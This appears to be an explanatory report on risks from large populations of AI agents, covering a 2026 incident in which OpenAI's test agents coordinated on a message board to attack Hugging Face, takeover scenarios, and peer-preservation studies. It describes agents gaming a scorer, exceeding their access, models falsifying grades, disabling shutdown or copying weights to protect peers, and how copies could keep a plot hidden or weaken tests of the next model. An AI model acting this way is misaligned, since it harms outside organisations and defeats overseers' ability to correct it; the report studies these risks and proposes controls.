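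Critics argue that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the result and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some want outside bodies to have a right of access, as aviation accident investigators do. Others point out that OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied much more data when the first set proved too small. The account of the main events is still fairly reliable, because OpenAI's report gives a similar timeline and Hugging Face recognised the stolen credentials from its own investigation. Outsiders have little beyond OpenAI's word on how the behaviour arose and how common it was in training.

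### An outlier or a warning?

Cotra's personal assessment is much more alarming than the joint report. In her view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that developers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a judgement, since there is no scale for measuring that distance. She expects agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months. She acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been worried about human reviewers instead of a scorer. She told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

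OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It says its products have protections that these tests lacked. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level.

The description "outlier" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report. The full sequence of events may have been rare, but the company had seen its main parts before. In May, agents improvised a message board in response to impossible tasks, and a team at the company noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to another board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports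 that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

### From one company's computers to an economy

A developer could have given a single agent an impossible task and measured how often it started probing its surroundings. That test would not have shown whether the agent would recruit other agents, give up its own task for them, or join an attack because they had joined.

The conditions at OpenAI made cooperation unusually easy. One company ran all the agents on shared infrastructure, gave them similar tasks and used mostly one model. The investigators suggest that this common background may explain how agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. The agents also had no reason to compete, because one agent passing its test did not hurt the others' chances, so they lost almost nothing by sharing tricks.

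Agents that work for different people often compete. If a patient's agent finds a way to jump the queue for a scan, it loses that advantage by telling other patients' agents. We should therefore expect less cooperation in an economy than on OpenAI's board, at least when something is scarce. But some obstacles affect every agent equally. If a hospital's portal blocked all automated requests, one agent could publish a way around the block without losing anything, and thousands of others could use it. Impossible tasks are also common outside tests, since a patient can easily ask for an appointment that doesn't exist.

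These agents found a way to connect through a service they all needed for ordinary work, though OpenAI had not built a connection between them. Agents across the economy share many such services, including code-hosting sites and booking portals. A hospital's agents might therefore be part of a multi-agent system even if the hospital never set one up.

Better safeguards on each agent could reduce this risk by more than their effect on a single run suggests. If safeguards had cut the number of willing agents a hundredfold, about seven would have joined the attack instead of 700, perhaps too few to sustain a board. But a single agent could still publish stolen credentials where others would find them. Someone could also deliberately recreate OpenAI's conditions by running many copies of one model with a common goal and no safeguards. OpenAI expects hackers to do this soon.

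## Could many copies together escape human control?

Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within days of the attack. *Loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. Some researchers think large numbers of copies could cause this, even if no copy were more capable than a skilled person.

### Winning by number

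Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier accounts had mostly imagined one machine far more intelligent than people, which might invent new weapons or manipulate anybody it spoke to. Karnofsky assumes only that AI can do whatever a remote worker can do at a computer. He leaves open why AI systems would turn against people and asks what would happen if they did it together.

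His estimate of their number draws on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036, training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could then supply

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

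of running time, or about 317 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber Google's staff more than a thousandfold and the US armed forces, with reserves, more than a hundredfold, and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends on the ratio between the two costs. Cotra's central estimate of the cost of running such a system is about ten times higher, which alone would reduce the number of copies to roughly 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using all her central estimates would instead increase it. Either number is far above the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026.

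In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. People could still unplug the servers, so the copies need some that nobody will switch off. They might pay or trick people to get them to rent servers, or falsify a company's records so that its servers appear to be doing the company's own work. Until they are ready, most of the copies behave well. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to act together.

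Amodei's scenario is set much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that computer clusters planned for about 2027 could run millions of instances of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million instances at ten times human speed would do as much work as 50 million people, the population of his imaginary "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the main question is whether it would.

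### A breakdown without a plot

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes another route and rejects the picture of one malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In the first part of his account, people hand more and more work to systems trained to improve whatever people can measure. Reported crime falls and official statistics look good, while actual conditions get worse and fewer people can tell.

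In the second part, training also produces some systems that seek influence. These are hard to weed out because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. People correct the small failures they see, and automation spreads. Then a war, a large cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts many automated systems at once. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence no longer have that reason, and a military commander might find that an order has no effect.

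In this account, the systems don't need to communicate with each other, because the disaster itself changes what each of them stands to gain. That makes it harder to prevent than a conspiracy, since there are no messages to intercept. However, the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a general collapse, so they might try to prevent one. This gives them a good reason not to start a disaster, but it offers less protection when the disaster has another cause. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

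### What would have to be true

Taken together, these accounts need five conditions:

- **A shared aim.** Enough copies pursue the same outcome, and it conflicts with human control.
- **Coordination.** They can act together, through messages or because each responds to the same event.
- **Concealment.** People don't find out in time, or don't act on what they find.
- **Ability.** The copies can carry out a long plan against people who resist it.
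- **Access.** They hold computers, money or infrastructure that people can't quickly take back.

The evidence on each condition is more useful than an overall probability calculated by multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities. Multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent, but a more capable model would probably be better at both coordinating and hiding. If five conditions each had a 30% probability, the chance of all five would be about 0.2% if they were independent and 30% if they always occurred together.

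### Do copies share an aim?

A drive for self-preservation would give copies of a model little reason to work together. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, their goals differ, and on a crowded server they would compete. Copies share a goal only if it concerns something outside themselves, such as finishing a task or making sure that future models keep certain values. The closest example so far is the experiment described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave false labels that would have influenced how future models behaved.

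Amodei doubts that training must produce a shared drive for power. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek it everywhere. He thinks supporters of this argument mistake vague reasoning about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still considers the danger real, because training also produces strange behaviour that nobody predicted. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players.

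If Amodei is right, a conspiracy of unrelated models becomes less likely, because each would probably be strange in its own way. But copies of one model would all have the same peculiarity.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), the University of California study mentioned earlier, tested whether models protect one another. Potter and colleagues gave a model a job at a fictional AI company, where it could learn about its past work with another AI agent. In one task, the model had to grade 20 of the other agent's answers, and an honest grade would have led to that agent's shutdown. In another, the company was about to close a server, and the model had to save only files updated since the start of 2025. The other agent's weights were in a file from 2024, so the model was supposed to leave them behind.

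All eight models tested sometimes protected another AI agent by inflating its grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights. The rates reached 99% for agents the model had worked well with. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro changed the date on a weights file so that the file would qualify to be moved. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeal process.

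An important objection to earlier shutdown tests is that their prompts stressed how much the goal mattered. According to Kahn, a Google DeepMind team found that self-preservation almost vanished without such language, and that companies' real prompts rarely include it. The objection applies less to the California research, because Dawn Song, who led it, said that her team's prompts contained no such language.

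Her team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Possible explanations include role-play, imitation of training text and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication with five of the models, makes it much less likely that models protect other agents because they are fellow AIs. It confirmed that models protect agents more when they have worked well together, though some rates differed considerably from the original ones. The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection of the person and the AI did not differ significantly.

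The models covered for any colleague, human or artificial. This counts strongly against the idea that they favour their own kind, and such models don't seem likely to join a plan to harm people. The replication also tested five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and found that the smaller ones generally protected other agents more. We would expect the larger ones to protect them more if the behaviour came from strategic alliances between capable systems.

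Using one agent to supervise another can fail even if the two have no alliance. For example, a hospital that asks one agent to decide whether a faulty booking agent should stay in service could get a false answer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another agent, but in only 1% when it did not, so a test of the model alone would have produced the lower figure.

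### Finding a way to act together

The evidence is stronger for coordination than for any of the other conditions. The agents in the Hugging Face attack built their own message board and divided up the work without a leader. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, two months before the attack, so it assessed the risks from leading models without this evidence.

Most of those agents ran on one model and one company's systems, and they were not competing. Copies in different companies would first have to find each other. Karnofsky suggests they could open email accounts, but each message would give somebody a chance to notice. The experiments on hidden messages described earlier suggest models can disguise some of what they write, though usually not well enough to get past an equally capable overseer.

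Copies of one model might need fewer messages than people would to coordinate, because they can predict each other's choices, as in the earlier example of rival pricing agents. This works best for simple decisions, such as whether to report something. Prediction helps much less with dividing up a complicated job, because identical copies in identical situations would all choose the same part.

### Can 10,000 copies keep a secret?

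Suppose that a plan involves *n* copies and that each has a probability *q* of exposing it, perhaps by telling a person or by making a careless mistake. If these chances are independent, the plan stays hidden with probability

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

A secret plan is harder to hide when more copies are involved. If each of 10,000 copies independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

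But if all the copies make the same decision, there is only one chance of exposure instead of 10,000, and the plan stays hidden with a probability of 99.9%. Between these extremes, the copies might form groups whose members decide alike, for example because they have similar tasks and instructions.

| Number of independent decisions among the 10,000 copies | Chance that the plan stays hidden |
|---|---|
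| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Which row is closest to the truth depends on where the 0.1% comes from. If it is the chance that training produced a model with a firm habit of reporting such plans, the copies will all make the same decision. If it comes from randomness in a model's choice of words, or from the different things copies read while working, the chances will be closer to independent. Mistakes are probably much more independent than intentions. If the chances were independent, 10,000 copies would each need a *q* of about one in 100,000 to have a 90% chance of keeping the secret. Today's agents make far too many errors for that. For example, one of OpenAI's agents accidentally posted under another's name.

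None of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board alerted a person. By the rule of three, this gives an upper limit of about one in 400 for the chance that an agent would do so. The true chance could be one in 1,000 or one in a million, and a large group would be far more likely to keep a secret at the lower rate. The rule also assumes that the agents decided independently, which was far from true. They were not planning to overpower anyone either, so we can't tell whether a more sinister plan would have led some of them to speak up.

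Exposing a plan doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw an earlier message board in June and let the test continue. If people act on only one exposure in ten, the effective chance of exposure per copy falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the probability that a plan by 10,000 independent copies stays hidden rises from 0.005% to 37%.

The patient conspiracy that Karnofsky describes is harder to keep secret than a quick one. Even if all the copies decide alike, they face new situations each day, any of which could expose the plan. If the chance of exposure is 0.1% per day, the plan has a 69% chance of staying secret for a year but less than a 3% chance for ten years.

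At present, models often reveal their misbehaviour in their written reasoning. A model classified Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the replication and found that, in 99% of the cases where Kimi misbehaved, it had recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice anyway. A company that reads such reasoning would catch a great deal of misbehaviour, as long as models keep writing their reasoning down honestly.

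Training can make misbehaviour less visible without making it rarer. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* compared three training stages of a small model, OLMo-3-7B. The rate of copying another agent's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of pretending to comply when under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The total for all four types of misbehaviour barely changed, but a developer who tracked only the copying would have concluded that training had reduced misbehaviour. This comparison covered a single small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

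### Ability and access

After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

His account of the attack goes further than the evidence. He describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective, but many believed they had already failed their own tasks and had little left to sacrifice. The time limit is a personal estimate, and he gives no calculation for it. He also runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. However, he says Anthropic should behave as if the attack had happened there, and the slower pace he calls for would apply to it too.

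Even if the prediction came true, people might not lose control. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be less than 1% of the world's annual output. Most hijacked devices also couldn't run the agents. A home router or an office laptop can send spam or disguise where an attack comes from, but a leading model needs servers with specialised chips and a lot of memory. These servers are mostly in data centres, whose owners pay for the electricity and would usually notice somebody else using their machines. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, but they are less capable.

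This shortage of suitable computers is also a serious obstacle for Karnofsky's copies, at least at first. He answers that they could earn money and rent servers instead of stealing them. Agents can already make payments, and Karnofsky points out that customers can rent computing power without appearing in person. However, renting enough for 300 million copies would be one of the largest purchases in history and hard to hide from the sellers.

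The copies would also have to stay competent for months against people trying to stop them. METR estimates that the length of task an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time is at least 16 hours. A group can divide a long project into shorter tasks, as OpenAI's agents did, but someone still has to notice which parts have failed. The same agents spent days trying to get past a check that, as far as investigators know, did not exist.

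No public evidence shows that agents hold independent authority over weapons, power grids or other infrastructure on the scale that these scenarios require. Karnofsky expects people to give agents this authority because doing so will be profitable. That forecast is reasonable, but it means the argument is mainly about a future in which agents have that authority.

### Would other agents give the plan away?

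The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the assumption that AI systems would side with each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among extremely capable systems, by training them differently, giving them opposing tasks and restricting what they remember and say to each other. Collusion becomes harder as the participants become more diverse and as more of them could disrupt it.

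Some of this diversity arises without planning. A bank's agent, for example, has good reason to report a customer's agent that is trying to defraud the bank. If a plan to seize computers needed ten systems from unrelated developers to stay silent, and each independently had a 50% chance of reporting it, all ten would stay silent about once in 1,000 cases. On this view, a large population of agents working for rival principals is safer than a small one.

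Amodei calls this idea the "balance of power" objection and doubts that it is enough. AI companies use similar methods to make their models safe, and those methods may fail together. A 20% chance of a flaw that silences all ten systems would raise the chance that they all stay silent from about 0.1% to 20%. Training costs may also limit the world to very few base models. Attack may be easier than defence too, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a hospital's network, while the agents guarding it have to find them all.

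The peer-preservation experiments partly support each side. Models from six companies protected other agents, which suggests that buying the supervisor from a different company isn't enough. But they protected an agent less when their earlier dealings with it had gone badly, so Drexler's advice to control what a checking system knows and remembers could help. A company could use a fresh instance for each check and tell it nothing about its relationship with the agent or what will happen after a low grade.

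Karnofsky's reply to the balance-of-power objection is less convincing. The objection is that systems built by competitors for opposing purposes won't have goals that unite them. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. That is true, but it assumes the systems would be willing to coordinate, which the objection disputes. Two systems could both have goals that people dislike and still have no reason to help each other.

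### Slow spread and watchful institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question how agents would gain so much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is usually the slowest because organisations must change how they work. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Where mistakes could kill people, regulation and the need for reliable performance slow adoption further.

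In their view, this gives people many chances to discover a dangerous system. Before anyone put an agent in charge of a power grid, it would have to work well in less important jobs, where its failures would do limited damage and lead to new rules. They also favour ordinary defences such as restricted access and monitoring, which can contain a system even if its goals are bad.

The adoption figures from 2026 mostly fit this account. Agents are common in software, but smaller firms hardly increased their use of agents in the year before McKinsey's survey. Institutions can also respond quickly to a shock. Within two months of the Hugging Face attack, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. This counts against scenarios in which people see warning signs and do nothing, though one voluntary commitment doesn't show that institutions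 will keep up.

The argument is weaker against agents that take access without permission, because slow adoption limits only the access people choose to give. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in less than a day, even though Hugging Face had not adopted them. Any organisation connected to the internet can be a target.

Karnofsky and Christiano would also object that good behaviour in unimportant jobs proves little if a system behaves well only until it has enough power. This is a fair point about testing, but it creates a problem for their own scenarios, because if adoption takes 20 years, the copies have to hide their intentions for 20 years, through many new versions and errors. Slow adoption and the difficulty of keeping a secret are therefore much stronger objections together than either is alone. Even together, they are weak objections to Christiano's breakdown scenario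 if the systems have no plan to hide and simply respond to a disaster when it happens.

### A few thousand copies in one laboratory

Both objections are much weaker inside an AI company. The company doesn't need decades to adopt its own agents, and it often uses them before outsiders can. The agents may run on a single model and share infrastructure, which makes coordination easier. They also work close to what matters most for control, including the training data, tests and weights of the next model.

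Amodei says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If a few thousand agents doing this work shared an aim, they could alter the next model's training to give it the same aim, then weaken the tests that might reveal the change. They wouldn't have to spread across the internet, because the company would sell the new model to the public and customers would supply the computers and permissions.

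Nobody has observed many copies of an AI escaping human control together. The closest evidence comes from simulations, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage at the fictional laboratory. Potter and colleagues also repeated their weight-copying test in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. But the situation was staged, and copying a file in a test is much easier than removing a leading model's weights from a well-guarded company.

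A small group can also keep a secret more easily. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, 3,000 copies would keep it hidden about 5% of the time, and 100 copies about 90% of the time. Conspirators would therefore do best with the smallest group that could carry out the plan. This means the risk from secret plans depends more on what a small number of agents can access than on how many agents exist.

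Keeping all the agents in one place has advantages. A company can record everything its agents do, check actions before they take effect and switch off its own machines. People can also study each system more closely when there are only a few. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and each deployment gets more human work. He added that this would still leave some risk.

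Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of copies low could also create a danger. If people restricted advanced AI to a small share of the world's computers, a single copy that escaped would find plenty of unused machines and little competition for them. It could start with a few hacked or rented servers and multiply from there. It would still have to get out with its own weights and find machines able to run them.

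Wide deployment matters more after people discover a plan to escape control. If all the copies are in one company's data centres, cutting the power can stop them. If the same model also runs hospitals' booking systems, banks' payments and thousands of companies' software, people would have to find the affected copies among the harmless ones, or shut them all down and do without their work.

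## Can a large population of agents be tested, limited and withdrawn?

Switching off a faulty agent gets harder as people come to rely on it, even if the agent does nothing to resist. Suppose the hospital's booking desk once had 20 clerks, who each handled 100 requests a day. An agent now handles most of the 2,000 daily requests, and the hospital has kept four clerks for the difficult ones. In the agent's first week, while all 20 clerks still worked there, the hospital could have switched it off over a single doubtful cancellation. A year later, switching it off would leave 1,600 requests a day unanswered. A manager who learns that the agent loses five appointments a day might reasonably keep it running, because patients would be worse off without it.

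Besides being short of staff, the hospital may find that its four remaining clerks have forgotten how to run the desk by hand and that newer ones never learned. It may also have rebuilt its work around the agent, for example by rearranging the scanner's schedule every few minutes, which no clerk could do. Cutting the staff and rebuilding the work probably both made sense at the time. Sixteen spare clerks cost money every day, and a hospital that kept them would look wasteful beside one that didn't.

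The disruption from withdrawing agents also depends on which base models other hospitals use. If only one hospital loses its agents, it could send its patients to its neighbours for a week. But if the neighbours' agents run on the same base model and the developer withdraws it, they will all have backlogs too.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need shrinks, and deliberate influence may shrink with it. People who earn less can buy less, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Changes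 in one system can also speed up changes in another, for instance when companies spend the profits from automation on lobbying for looser rules. In the worst case, people would lose the means to shape their future or even to support themselves.

This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its principal asked. Competition is enough to cause it, since a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to a faster and cheaper rival. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A hospital might stop training clerks two years before any agent could do the job well, and then have to use whatever agent was available.

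Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account has society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. All the feedback in it reinforces the trend, whereas people have often organised against new technologies or changed how they used them. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because an upheaval could also leave people with less control. Jedlička also names lock-in and emotional attachment among the forces that will shape the future of AI, and both make a technology harder to remove.

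Others object that truthful, loyal agents would warn people about the drift, and people could then vote to stop it or to share the profits from AI. But loyal agents don't remove conflicts between the people they serve. Two states in an arms race could each have a loyal AI diplomat and still fail to reach an agreement. It is unclear whether such problems would become easier or harder to solve if everyone had a better adviser, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment depends on the answer.

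### Why the last human check may disappear

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey what economics can say about markets and companies that use agents. They describe a feedback loop in which agents produce training data as they work, which improves them, and a company can copy the improvement to all its agents at once. An organisation that gave up its agents would therefore lose a service that was still improving.

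People may not keep the final say over decisions, even though it is an obvious protection against dependence. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which several people or agents check the same decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new one. The fewest errors remain if the checkers with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors go last, so people may lose the final say if agents achieve a higher ratio.

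Suppose 10% of a hospital's draft bookings are wrong. A clerk corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, while an agent corrects 90% and spoils 1%. If both check every booking, 2.7% end up wrong when the clerk checks last, compared with 1.5% when the agent does. Having the clerk check last therefore adds 12 errors per 1,000 bookings. This calculation leaves out the value of having somebody who could notice that the agent had begun to deceive people, and who could still do the job if the agent stopped. That value is hard to measure, so a hospital under pressure to reduce errors may ignore it.

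Hadfield and Koh also discuss an extreme model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from ones that multiply faster, the fast multipliers take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The machines don't need goals for this to happen. The result follows from strong assumptions, though, and people still decide how many computers to build and what to run on them. Hadfield and Koh mostly pose research questions, and they warn that economists know too little about AI behavior to assume that agents act like people.

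### What happened when companies withdrew models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users' attachment kept the model in service for those six months, without any action by the model itself. GPT-4o was a chat model, so people can become dependent without agents. The protest is also an example of the collective action that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios, although these users were defending an AI system.

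The US government forced a much larger withdrawal in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked for Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days. Bove (2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce".

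The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more legitimate programming work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

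A government and a developer can therefore withdraw a leading model worldwide within hours. The case is much weaker evidence of how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that organisations depend on, because few could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. The hospital with four clerks and no substitute for its agent would build up a backlog of 28,800 requests in 18 days without it.

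OpenAI's interruptions were even less disruptive, because its long-running model and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack were both internal. No customers lost a service when the company shut off access. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove what its agents have left behind, and other agents can still use it, as they did after that attack.

Customers can prepare for a withdrawal by arranging a substitute from a different developer. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), points out that using several cloud companies offers no protection if a government restricts the model's developer. Such a restriction could also block an older model from the same developer.

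### Who could stop the agents?

Anthropic could suspend its models because it controlled access to them, but nobody can suspend a whole population of agents that has many developers and owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts agents into three tiers by the rules they share. The table applies these tiers to hospitals.

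| Shared governance | Example | Basis for trust between agents | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A hospital's own triage and booking agents | The hospital knows where both came from | The hospital |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Ten hospitals' agents on a regional booking exchange | The exchange vouches for its members | Each hospital can stop its own agents, and the exchange can exclude any of them |
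| No central authority | Patients' agents from many companies, using public websites | Credentials that an agent can check, if there are any | Each owner can stop only their own |

Most companies are still in the top row. The Gradient Institute's researchers consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding is an exception, because a coding agent often starts others to work on parts of a task. But a hospital can move to the bottom row without deciding to. If patients send their own agents to a booking page designed for people, the hospital's agent has to deal with agents that the hospital didn't choose or test.

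The framework lists possible controls for each kind of failure and who could apply them, but it does not prescribe any. It also does not cover the gradual loss of human influence, because many handovers to agents could cause this even if each handover looks reasonable and well controlled.

### Identifiers and records

In June, Anthropic had to cut off all its users because it couldn't tell them apart. Identifiers would allow a narrower response to a faulty agent. If every booking agent carried a credential that named its owner and base model, a hospital could refuse the agents with a known fault and keep serving the rest. Alan Chan and colleagues, among others, have called for such infrastructure. Hadfield and Koh compare it to registering people and companies, which lets courts and trading partners know whom they are dealing with.

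Identifiers also make it harder for one agent to pose as many. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. A patient whose agent used 88 names could take 88 places in a queue for scans. A credential tied to a verified person would let the hospital count all 88 as one patient.

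No identity system for agents is used widely enough to show how well such systems work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the technical standards exist but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, which a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved by automatically issuing the certificates they need for secure connections. Agents that people run on their own computers would be harder to cover, since nobody can make their owners register them. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Designers can make credentials expire quickly, but this is awkward for agents that run for months.

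A register that ties every agent to a person could also reveal what that person buys, reads and asks a doctor. Governments have used identity systems for control before. Hadfield and Koh mention that the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its people in the 4th century BCE to make them easier to tax and conscript.

Detailed records of past behaviour also have mixed effects. They let others avoid an agent that has cheated, which gives its owner a reason to prevent cheating. But many customers may choose the few agents with long, favourable records even when a newer agent is better, which would increase dependence on those few.

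### Permissions, limits and staged release

Narrow permissions mainly reduce the harm from each failure, and many companies already rely on them. The customer-facing agents that the Gradient Institute's researchers found mostly did limited jobs, such as extracting information from forms or answering questions from a handbook. Narrow permissions also make agents less flexible. For example, an agent that may only follow a handbook can't help a patient whose problem the handbook doesn't cover.

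Other limits restrict how fast and how much agents can act. A *circuit breaker* is a software rule that stops an agent after too many actions or too much spending within a given time. The best evidence for such rules comes from finance, where a five-second halt interrupted the crash of 2010. The threshold is hard to choose, since a low one could stop the hospital's agent on a busy Monday and a high one might never take effect. Some feedback loops can be prevented without a circuit breaker. For the patients' agents that booked scans at several hospitals, a limit of one open booking per patient would remove the cause, but the hospitals would need a shared way to identify patients to enforce it.

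No shared switch exists to stop a failure that spreads across many companies' platforms, so someone would have to coordinate the companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after halting everyone's agents.

Releasing agents in stages reduces the number of people a fault affects before someone notices it. It works less well for harm that depends on contact between agents, because a small trial has less contact. The compromised agents in the earlier example had a 4% chance of infecting each agent they contacted. In a trial where each agent contacts ten others, one case leads to an average of 0.4 new ones, and every outbreak soon dies out. After a full release with 50 contacts per agent, each case leads to an average of two. Counting failures in the trial would not reveal this risk, but a developer who measured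 the average number of new cases per existing case at every stage could stop the release before that number reached one, above which outbreaks can keep growing.

### A mix of base models

Using different base models makes it less likely that all agents will fail at once, though models from different companies still share many mistakes. It also leads to more unfamiliar encounters between agents. If all booking agents run on one model, testers have one kind of pairing to examine, but with ten models they have 55, including each model paired with itself. The two simulated drivers described earlier, who followed different national conventions for letting an ambulance pass, show what can go wrong in a mixed pair.

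A mix of models gives little protection if the agents simply agree with each other. Developers train models to be agreeable, and agents that discuss a decision tend to move towards the majority view. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which one persuasive hostile agent reduced a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An easy partial remedy is to have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers.

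Customers may not choose variety on their own. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of the same type might work better together, which would make the most popular type more attractive to each new buyer. A hospital that chose a less common model would face any compatibility problems alone, while its neighbours would share the benefit of the region's agents not all failing together. An insurer or regulator could encourage variety by charging more for dependence on the most common model.

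### Sharing reports of failures

Incident reporting can limit how long a shared fault does damage. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use agents with the same fault, and each failure has a 50% chance of being noticed. Each hospital will have had two failures on average by the time it notices the fault, or about 2,000 in total if every hospital has to discover it alone. If the first hospital to notice could warn the rest instantly, there would be about two failures across all the hospitals. Real warnings take longer and some hospitals would ignore them, but reporting could still prevent many failures.

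At present, organisations tend to keep the incidents they discover to themselves, because reporting them can help attackers, invite lawsuits or embarrass the organisation. False alarms also do more harm when many organisations depend on the same model. If 1,000 hospitals switched off their agents because of a mistaken report, the warning would cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Anyone reporting a fault therefore has to say how serious it is and which agents have it, which is another use for identifiers.

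### Testing agents together

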